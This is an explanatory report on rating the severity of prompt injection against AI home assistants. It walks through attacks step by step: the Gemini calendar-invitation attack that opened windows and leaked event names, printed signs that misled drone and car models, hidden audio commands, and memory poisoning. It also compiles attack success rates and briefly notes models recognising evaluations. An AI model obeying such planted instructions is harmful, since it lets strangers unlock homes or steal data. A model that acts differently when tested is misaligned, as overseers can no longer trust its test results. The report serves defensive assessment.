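# Prompt injection in AI assistants that control homes and devices: how to rate its severity

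## What is being rated, and the example used throughout

Prompt injection is a security flaw in software built on large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them. A chatbot that only answers questions can do limited harm this way. An AI assistant in a home may also read its owner's calendar, run a heater, unlock a door or open a window, and an attacker's text can trigger these actions. Rating the flaw's severity means judging how bad the result would be and how easily an attacker could bring it about. The rating depends on the assistant's design and the devices it controls, as well as on the model.

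### How an assistant turns text into action

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "heater: on", and software outside the model carries it out. That software adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model continues. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this loop in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Because of the loop, an event title returned by a calendar reaches the model in much the same way as the owner's question.

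Larger assistants divide the work among several agents, each with its own tools. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini assistants did this at the time of the study. One model, the orchestrator, handles the conversation with the user, breaks the request into a series of tasks and assigns each one to an agent. If the user wants to meet a colleague, the orchestrator starts a calendar agent, which has tools for finding a free hour and sending an invitation. Other agents handle email, files and Google Home, the service that controls lights, thermostats, locks and other appliances.

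Google built two limits into this arrangement. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, and each agent's working text stays private to that agent. But an agent must still report its output to the orchestrator to be useful. If the calendar agent reports an event title that contains an instruction, that instruction reaches the only component that can start the home agent. Nassi and colleagues found that an attacker could reach the appliances from the calendar this way.

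Memory determines how long the instruction lasts. The session context holds the current conversation, including everything the tools have returned, and disappears when the session ends. Long-term memory persists across sessions; in Gemini it includes "Saved Info", a store of user preferences. In an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's memory, and the app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The attack is one of eleven cases in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions.

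### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's, perhaps to get an answer the product should refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never opens the assistant but controls something it will read, such as a web page, a shared file or an email. The user is often the person harmed. NIST also distinguishes the two by who mounts the attack.

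David C gives a recruitment example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. An employer asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The candidate had no access to the employer's system beyond the ability to apply for a job. Home assistants are exposed in the same way because their owners want them to read what other people send. Owners rarely have reason to attack their own devices, so the indirect form is the one that matters for the rating.

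### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

SQL injection is the older flaw that most resembles prompt injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a carelessly written website pastes whatever visitors type into its database commands, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database execute it. NIST calls the two flaws similar because in both, data and instructions travel through the same channel.

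David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but considers the comparison dangerous, because it can lead engineers to wait for an equivalent fix that may never arrive. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which deliver the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the owner's request and the stranger's calendar title as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them.

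Developers wrap each portion of the text in tags that mark it as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each source its proper authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags govern what happens inside the model. They wrapped the same neutral web passages in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Then they applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, the style of the text outweighed the tags. The classifier gave passages written in the style of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags.

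The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about the source to 70% where it found the most. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from particular models, so we can infer little from it about how often a current commercial assistant would follow an injected instruction. In another of the paper's tests, plain injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. "Cannot reliably separate" is therefore the right description, because models often ignore an injected instruction but nothing in their construction guarantees that they will.

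Few specialists expect a guarantee against prompt injection soon. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), called the flaw a fundamental property of current language models and saw a need for new basic science. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model itself. A long record of broken defences supports this conjecture, but it has not been proved.

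In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI also conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information. The technology news site The Decoder objected that scams exploit human inattention and trust, whereas this weakness lies in the models' architecture. That is a fair objection about the cause, but it makes less difference to a rating. In either case, the assessor should assume that some attempts will succeed and look closely at what the assistant could then do.

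### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name, the "confused deputy", for a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and this destroyed the billing records.

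No part of that system had malfunctioned. Hardy traced the error to the moment when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission, which made previously correct code unsafe without changing it. The same can happen in a home. An owner who connects a door lock to an assistant that already reads strangers' invitations makes the flaw more severe, even though the model has not changed.

Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token of authority, a "capability", for each file. The compiler would then use its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, so the request to overwrite the billing file would fail. This remedy is hard to apply to an assistant because the model combines the owner's request with the stranger's words before it writes a tool call, and the call carries no reliable record of whose words produced it. *Agent Security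 is a Systems Problem* lists separating these sources as an open research challenge.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He concludes that the impact of an injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. This rule is useful for rating because it sets a sound upper limit on impact, and an assessor can apply it without knowing anything about the model. It is too pessimistic as an estimate of what will happen in a given home, because it leaves out the model's refusals and any barrier in front of the device.

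### Severity, likelihood, risk and residual risk

A flaw's severity combines how bad the result of exploiting it would be with how easy it is to exploit, as measured by a scoring method. The usual method for software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. NIST cautions in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

Risk describes the situation of particular people. One definition in NIST's glossary describes it as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that the event occurs. Methods define likelihood differently. Nassi and colleagues, who adapted a risk assessment from car security, score it by how practical an attack is, including the equipment, skill and preparation time required. A high score means that an attack would be easy to carry out, whether or not anyone is likely to try it.

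Residual risk is the risk that remains once defences are in place. David C expects that some risk of prompt injection will always remain, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate it may be a poor use for a language model.

Suppose two people use the same assistant software, and each has connected it to a motorised window. In both homes, a calendar invitation can make the assistant open the window. The first owner lives on the ground floor, publishes her email address for business and lets her calendar add invitations from anyone. The second lives on the ninth floor, and his calendar shows an invitation only after he has responded to it. The product has the same flaw in both homes and so gets the same score, but the first owner faces more risk. A stranger can easily get an invitation onto her calendar, and a burglar could climb through the window. In the second home, the stranger must first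 persuade the owner to respond, and a successful attack would probably do no more than make the room cold. If the first owner adopts the stricter calendar setting, her residual risk falls, but the severity of the product's flaw does not change.

### The example household

The example ratings all use one invented household, with a single owner and an assistant that has an orchestrator and several agents. Anyone who knows the owner's email address can send an invitation, and the calendar adds it without waiting for the owner to reply.

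| Part of the household | What the assistant can do with it |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Read, create and delete events |
| Lamp | Switch it on and off |
| Heater | Switch it on and off |
| Motorised window | Open and close it |
| Door lock | Lock and unlock it |
| Messaging app | Read and send messages |
| Outside device service | Exchange data and commands with another company's service for connected devices |

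At first, the household has no confirmation step, which would make an action wait for a person's approval. When the model writes a tool call, the surrounding software executes it.

In an example attack, a stranger sends the owner a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. When the owner asks what is on this week, the orchestrator starts the calendar agent. The agent returns the title along with the other events, which puts it in the session context. The orchestrator then starts the home agent, which opens the window. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack against Gemini, using their own accounts and appliances.

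According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), such a chain needs a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The household has several of each. The model's behaviour and any barriers the designers have added lie between source and sink, so anyone rating severity has four questions to answer.

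- **Who can write to the assistant?** For the calendar, anyone with the owner's address. The messaging app and the outside service may admit other people's text as well.
- **How often does the model obey?** The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts after which the assistant carries out the attacker's action.
- **What can the assistant do?** A lamp and a door lock are both a single tool call away, with very different results. Some actions also do more harm together than apart, such as reading the calendar to learn when the owner is out and then unlocking the door.
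- **What stops it?** A tool call does no harm until something executes it, so a barrier outside the model can still prevent the damage after the model has followed the attacker's instruction.

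## Text that outsiders can place before the assistant

A severity rating starts with attacker-controllable text, meaning any text, image or sound that an outsider can place where the assistant will process it. An attacker who cannot place any cannot inject a prompt, even if the model would follow every instruction it read. An assistant that reads invitations from anybody is more exposed than one that reads only what its owner types, even if both run the same model and control the same door lock.

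### From an invitation to an open window

The 2025 Gemini study by Nassi and colleagues traces the whole route from a stranger's text to a household appliance, and includes an attack on a window. It assumes an attacker with ordinary computer skills who knows the victim's email address.

1. The attacker sends an invitation with an instruction in its title, and Google Calendar adds the event.
2. The owner asks Gemini about upcoming events, and the title enters the orchestrator's context along with the others. Nothing has happened in the home yet.
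3. The owner replies with something ordinary, such as "thanks". The attacker chose that reply as the cue, so the orchestrator now starts the home agent, which opens the window.

The attack delayed its last step until the owner replied, which got around Google's rule that only the orchestrator may start an agent. The orchestrator then planned its response from a conversation that already contained the attacker's event title. The delay also makes the cause hard to spot, since an owner who says "thanks" and hears a window motor has little reason to suspect a meeting invitation. The event stays on the calendar after the session ends, so the assistant can read the title again the next time the owner asks about that date.

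The researchers opened a window and turned on a boiler and lights this way through Gemini's mobile app. The study covers 14 scenarios and three assistants: the Gemini web application, the mobile application and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant.

| Type of attack | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Corrupting one session | Offensive speech, spam, phishing |
| Corrupting long-term memory | Disinformation |
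| Misusing the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Starting a different agent | Opening windows, switching on the boiler, switching lights |
| Starting another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming the user's video through Zoom, stealing meeting titles, stealing emails, spreading a worm |

Nassi and colleagues argued for three of these scenarios without a new demonstration. They inferred phishing from the spam test, in which the assistant gave the user a link of the attacker's choosing. For the disinformation scenario, they relied on a memory attack that another researcher had already shown. They extrapolated from the theft of emails to a worm, in which the attacker would send the same malicious message to the victim's contacts. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers filmed the attacks working, which proves that the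 route existed, but did not report how often attempts failed.

One attack needed two invitations. The first made Gemini write a web address containing the names of the day's events. The second made it open that address when the user said thanks, which sent the names to a server that logged them. An assessor who considers each message separately could miss a combination like this.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In its published response, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks on working products. It still gave the work high priority. Google says it now requires the user's confirmation for risky operations such as device control, has improved its filters for suspicious links and injected instructions, and has rerun the original attacks internally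 with many variations. The attacks probably no longer work in their published form, but any assistant that feeds calendar titles to a model with control over devices is open to the same kind of attack.

### One click, no clicks or half a click

Security researchers often describe an attack by what the victim has to do. A one-click attack needs some action, such as opening a link, and a zero-click attack needs none. Nassi and colleagues concede that their attack could count as one-click, because the user must first ask about meetings or emails. But people check both several times a day, so the researchers argue that the attack is effectively zero-click and settle on the label "1/2-click".

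The name is a compromise, but the argument behind it is sound. A careful user can avoid suspicious links but cannot reasonably stop asking what is on this week, because that is what the assistant is for. Still, in the attacks on appliances, the victim had to do a little more than the name suggests, asking the question and then giving a suitable reply in the same session. An owner who read the answer and closed the app would have escaped that time, though the researchers made this less likely by using several common replies as cues. A rating should record which actions the attack needs and how often owners perform them, since the number of clicks shows neither.

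Some assistants process incoming text without being asked. Nassi and colleagues cite Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, which summarises notifications as messages arrive. They expect true zero-click attacks on such products but did not demonstrate one.

### How the channels compare

An assistant may take in outside text through a dozen routes, which differ in ways that affect the severity rating. The table compares seven that matter in a home.

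| Channel | Who can write to it | What the attacker must know | Is delivery automatic? | What leads the assistant to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar event title | Anyone, or only some senders, depending on the settings | Email address | Yes, under the most open setting | The owner asks about upcoming events |
| Email subject | Almost anyone | Email address | Yes, unless a spam filter intervenes | The owner asks about recent emails |
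| Title of a shared file | Anyone able to share a file with the owner | Email address | Usually | The owner asks about recent documents |
| Phone notification | Anyone able to message the owner through an app on the phone | Phone number or account name | Yes, unless the app blocks the sender | Nothing further, if the assistant summarises notifications automatically |
| Web page or public listing | Anyone able to publish one | Nothing about the owner | No, the assistant has to find it | The owner asks a question that leads there |
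| Device name | Anyone with access to the home's device account, such as a former housemate | How to get into the account | Yes, once saved | The owner asks about a device or controls one |
| Output of an outside service | The company that runs it, and anyone whose text it passes on | Depends on the service | Yes, once connected | The owner uses the service, or it sends an update |

The evidence is strongest for calendar titles and email subjects. On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair say that Google Docs titles also work, although the demonstrations they describe in detail used invitations and emails. They class requests for recent documents as less frequent than requests for emails or meetings, so an attacker using a shared file might wait longer.

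Attackers can also put instructions in web pages and public listings. Nassi and colleagues warn of "digital mines" on services such as Google Maps and YouTube. For instance, an attacker might register a fake restaurant with an instruction in its name, and a user looking for dinner nearby would bring it into the conversation. The attacker doesn't need an email address, but cannot choose the victim or know whether that person's assistant controls a window. A burglar would therefore gain little from this method, though it might appeal to someone who wanted to steal data from any user who came across the listing.

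The entries for device names and outside services follow from how a home assistant works, and the Gemini study did not test either. An assistant has to read the lamps' names to identify the one its owner means. If a former housemate renamed a lamp before moving out, the new name would reach the model the same way a calendar event title does. Few outsiders can rename a device, so device names deserve a lower exposure rating than the calendar, but owners are also less likely to expect a hidden message there.

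Some assistants collect outside material more freely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, point to self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw, which people connect to WhatsApp or Slack. These agents can fetch media from web pages, messages and other apps without the user's awareness, so nearly anyone may be able to write to them.

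### Calendar settings and the people they let through

Google Calendar has three settings for incoming invitations, and the choice greatly affects an attacker's reach. "From everyone", which the example household uses, automatically adds every invitation sent directly to the owner's address, according to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*. "Only if the sender is known" automatically adds invitations from the owner's contacts, people in the same organisation and anyone the owner has interacted with before, as Google defines interaction. "When I respond to the invitation in email" adds an invitation only after the owner responds.

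Google introduced the known-senders option in 2022 to deal with spam. Before that, Engadget reported, Google Calendar normally added emailed invitations from anyone, and users could prevent this only by turning off automatic adding altogether. The known-senders option also keeps a stranger's text away from an assistant that reads the calendar.

It is less clear which setting most people have. Nassi and colleagues assumed that most users keep the default and that it favours the attacker. Fernando Figueiredo writes in a help page for the scheduling service Zeeg that the limit on unknown senders is on by default for some users. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* describes a similar default, in which a stranger's event stays off the calendar until the recipient marks the sender as known and accepts. An assessor should therefore check the account's setting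 instead of assuming a default.

Some owners have good reasons to choose the open setting. Zeeg and Calendly, which arrange appointments between people who may never have met, explain how to switch to "From everyone" so that bookings appear automatically. Nassi and colleagues add that the known-senders setting can reveal to people that they are not in the user's contacts, which may deter some users from choosing it. The New School's *Manage Invitations in Google Calendar*, however, advises the university's members against accepting invitations from everyone and recommends that they add events only after responding.

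Limiting invitations to known senders does little to stop someone the owner knows. A former partner has almost certainly exchanged emails with the owner, and past interaction is enough to count as known, so deleting the contact may not help. Nassi and colleagues mention a spouse, boss or colleague who wants to find out where the user is, and a former friend who wants to get into the apartment through a window. Such people may also know which devices the home contains and when it is empty. The setting therefore blocks many strangers but still admits the few people most likely to have a personal motive. Requiring the owner to respond first is safer, though a former partner could send an invitation that the owner feels obliged to answer, perhaps about a shared bill.

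Even the strictest calendar setting leaves other routes open. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) explains that invitations from unknown senders would still arrive by email. If the assistant also reads email, the attacker can put the instruction in a subject line, as Nassi and colleagues did when they started a Zoom video stream from an email. In the example household, the attacker could also still use the messaging app. Changing the calendar setting lowers the exposure of one channel, so the overall rating should fall only if the others are closed or cannot lead to the same devices.

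### Written signs

A model that interprets camera images can also read the words in them. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether printed signs could redirect drones and vehicles controlled by such models. In this study, the attacker can place a sign in front of the vehicle's camera but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model, and can test signs on the model in advance.

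To design a sign, the researchers had another language model propose short commands, tried these on sample images and used the results to guide further proposals. An optimiser then searched for the combination of words and colours that worked on the most images. The researchers tested the signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with openly available parameters. The percentages below show how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

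| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a rooftop for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone identifying a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car choosing its next action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

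The drone and driving tests used images that the researchers had kept out of the design process. For the robot car, they printed the signs, put a second robot in the car's path and photographed the scene with the car's camera under varying light. The car should have stopped. GPT-4o's explanation identified the danger of a collision, but the model still ordered the car forward because it treated the sign as evidence that the way was safe. In a separate flight simulation, a drone always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs when a sign there said it was safe.

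Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer by mistake in up to a third of cases, so the sign accounts for only part of its rate in the columns with one. The figures also depend on how carefully the sign is designed. In the rooftop test with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase succeeded about 6% of the time even in optimised colours. Phrases from the researchers' list succeeded about 26% of the time in plain colours, and optimising both phrase and colours raised the rate to 73%. A passer-by with a handwritten sign would probably succeed less often.

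In a home, the equivalent risk would come from a doorbell camera or domestic robot that sends images to the assistant. A visitor could hold up a sign without knowing the owner's email address. Burbano and colleagues did not test household products, so their percentages should not go into a home rating unadjusted. They also suggest why a home may be easier to defend. A household can restrict commands to its own members, whereas a vehicle on a public road may have to follow a stranger directing traffic. That restriction would help against signs only if designers applied it to words the camera sees as well as to spoken requests.

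### Hidden audio

Some voice assistants now use models that process sound without first converting it to text. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide an instruction for such a model in an ordinary recording. CyberInsider reported on the work shortly before it was presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

The researchers alter speech, music or other sound in small steps, using the model's own parameters to calculate each change, until the model starts its response with words they have chosen. The model then treats those words as an instruction. The researchers make the alterations resemble the echo of a room, which is harder to notice than added noise. They also optimise each recording against many different user requests, so that it works whatever the user asks.

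The tests covered 13 models with openly available parameters. The researchers optimised each 15-second recording on 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including false statements, malicious links and unauthorised tool calls. SpeechGPT, an older model with a small vocabulary of sounds, was much harder to attack, with success rates of 15% to 42%.

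One attack made the three models that could use tools list the user's calendar events and email them to the attacker in 95%, 83% and 59% of attempts. The rate was lowest for Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

Chen and colleagues also tried their recordings on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Unauthorised tool calls succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent and 65% on Mistral's smaller one. The rate was 41% on a larger Mistral agent, which used a different language model from the one the researchers had used to prepare the recordings. For these tests they selected recordings that had already worked on their own copies of the models, so a newly made recording would probably succeed less often.

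This attack is much harder to prepare than a calendar invitation, because the attacker needs suitable hardware and the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. Preparing a one-minute clip took 32 minutes on two data-centre graphics processors, and a ten-minute clip took 107 minutes. Once the recording exists, though, delivery can be easy. Chen and colleagues point out that people ask assistants to process online videos and recorded conversations, and that anyone who joins an online meeting can add sound to the audio a meeting assistant processes.

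Futurism's *The Quiet Place* suggested that an attacker could hide the signal in a song or film playing in the background. Chen and colleagues did not test this. They supplied the audio to the models as data and left phones and smart speakers for future work. They also used acoustic measurements, not a listening test, to judge how noticeable the changes were. For a home rating, their results support treating a voice message or video that the assistant opens as attacker-controllable, but they do not establish that sound from a television could carry hidden commands to a smart speaker across the room.

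An older attack did reach physical devices. The University of Texas at San Antonio reported that its researchers tested inaudible voice commands on 17 smart devices and described how someone in an online meeting could attack a phone through the speaker of the computer beside it. This is evidence that a hidden command can travel through the air to a device. But the attack exploited the design of the microphone, so it doesn't show whether the subtle echoes in Chen and colleagues' recordings would also work through the air.

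## How often models obey injected instructions

Models often ignore injected instructions, so a stranger's text can reach a model and have no effect. How often models obey varies widely. In recent tests, a single attempt on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, while 15 attempts on an open model from Nvidia succeeded at least once 94.3% of the time. An assessor has to know how testers produced such a number before using it in a home rating.

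### What an attack success rate measures

Testers choose a task for the assistant and a goal for the attacker. In the example household, the task might be to answer the owner's question about the week's events, and the attacker's goal might be to open the window. The testers put the attacker's instruction in an event title and run the task many times. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the model writes the tool call that opens the window.

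Some tests also count broken scenarios, which are combinations of task and goal where at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test results published with the model in July, gives both measures. When the model was writing code, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, yet 13 of the 40 scenarios broke because the attacker had 200 attempts at each. The first figure is closer to the chance that one message works, and the second is closer to the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

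How often a model obeys injected instructions also depends on whether the attacker can adapt. A static test replays known attacks, which the developer may already have trained the model to ignore. An adaptive attacker watches how the model responds and revises the attack. One automated method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, generates candidate instructions, tries them on the model, drops the failures and develops the promising ones. SecurityWeek reported that in an email test, this method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. According to SecurityBrief, Google's researchers also found that simple defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did worse against adaptive ones. A low success rate on a static test is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an adaptive attacker.

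Real attackers cannot see the conversation they are attacking, a difficulty that some tests leave out. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes testing each injection on a varied set of conversation histories for this reason. Similarly, a stranger who sends a calendar invitation doesn't know what else is on the calendar or how the owner will phrase their question to the assistant.

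### Why rates from different tests do not compare

How often a model obeys injected instructions can vary widely between tests. Without added safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 obeyed 0.45% of injections when writing code and 29.7% when using a web browser. Models' rankings can also change. Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Claude Sonnet 5 when operating a computer through its screen, but worse when using a browser.

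The number of attempts can affect an attack's success rate just as much. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Developers also publish different measures. Another VentureBeat article compared Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026. Anthropic reported the share of attacks that succeeded in a browser, which was 31.5% before safeguards. OpenAI reported a robustness score (higher is better) for known attacks arriving through connectors, which are links to outside services. Converting OpenAI's score to a failure rate would not make the two figures comparable, because the attackers and settings would still differ.

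How often models obey injected instructions also varies by channel, which matters for a household with both a calendar and a messaging app. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists five models' scores on a test called LivePI. The rates range from 2% to 20% in its *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, but are 100% for all five models in its *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and a leaderboard does not explain how the attacks worked. Still, the gap is a good reason not to apply a rate measured on email to a group chat.

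### Figures from the developers

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is unusually detailed. The table gives the model's results with extended thinking, which makes it reason at length before it acts.

| Setting | Attacks | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and computer use (Gray Swan benchmark) | Selected from 1,130 that had worked on several models | 1 | 0.2% | Not given |
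| The same benchmark | The same | 15 | 2.0% | Not given |
| Coding | Adaptive, developed on earlier models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Adaptive | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Web browser | Written by professional testers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

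Gray Swan, a security company, built the benchmark in the first two rows with government institutes and several developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic also used it to test competitors' models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with 15 attempts. Attacks on Meta's Muse Spark succeeded 16.5% of the time with 15 attempts. Anthropic tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, but tested its own models without any. This makes Anthropic's lead more convincing, although its results still call for some caution because it was testing its competitors.

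Anthropic acknowledges that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life in one respect, because attackers can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. However, the coding test is more lenient than it looks, because the attacker developed its methods on earlier models and then applied them to Opus 5. Part of the low rate may therefore reflect attacks that suited other models better.

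Newer models have not reversed the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, followed in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that it largely matched Anthropic's leading models in adaptive coding and computer-use tests but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen. A home assistant that uses a small model to save money may therefore be less resistant to injection than the developer's best figures suggest.

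TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly through the chat and higher ones when they arrived through tools and outside content. A rating for a home assistant therefore needs indirect tests, because an attack can reach the assistant through content such as a calendar invitation.

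Tests can also mislead if the model recognises them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned, in a September update to its account of alignment testing, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations, according to OpenAI's highlights, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). These findings concern general conduct rather than prompt injection, but they are a reason to treat a very low rate of obedience in the laboratory as approximate.

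### Contests and independent tests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For prohibited actions, the category closest to making a home assistant open a window, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

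Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, but the paper's average across all categories is 12.7%, so the average must count or weight the attempts differently. The organisers also collected strong attacks from the contest into a benchmark. With ten attempts from it, an attacker could break nearly every behaviour tested in most models. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on this benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

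The next large contest produced much lower rates. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian and colleagues report 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

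The models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed between the 27.1% and 3.2% results, so the fall should not be read as an eightfold improvement. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, explains that the contest tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. A burglar who wants a window open while the owner is out doesn't need to keep the result out of the conversation, so the contest's rates may understate how often such an attack would succeed.

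Gray Swan publishes its own comparison of current models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. The probability that at least one of 15 different attacks worked was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Claude models were close behind Gemini. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it funds these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, though it also works with several of the developers it tests. The differences between models are far larger than any bias those ties could plausibly cause. An owner who runs a home assistant on one of the weaker open models should assume that an injection will work.

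None of these figures comes from a household. The small robot car experiments and the audio attack on calendar data, described under input channels, are closer to household conditions, but they used much more elaborate attacks than an instruction in an event title. The best available guide for a calendar-reading assistant on a leading commercial model is the single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, which ranged from 0.2% for Opus 5 to 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The calculations below use 1%, a reasonable round figure within that range.

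### What defences change

Developers teach models to ignore injected instructions by training them on examples. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate realistic injections, then trained Gemini to carry out the user's original request instead. OpenAI has taken this further with an attacking model that improves through self-play. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says this was partly because the company's latest models had already reached top scores on commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer expose their weaknesses.

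Other defences operate outside the model. Some check incoming content for anything that looks like an instruction, and others check the model's tool calls and block dangerous ones. For an earlier browser product, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut attacks' success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, with an adaptive attacker making 100 attempts in each environment. With both kinds of check switched on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5.

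That last result doesn't establish that the problem is solved, a possibility raised in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios that limit is 2.3%, and it applies only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what the assistant will meet.

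The checks also helped much less in some settings. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen without extended thinking, attacks succeeded in 0.39% of attempts without the check on incoming content and 0.43% with it. That is a difference of one attempt in 2,800, so the check had no measurable effect there. An assessor should therefore credit a defence only with the reduction measured in a similar setting.

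### From one attempt to many

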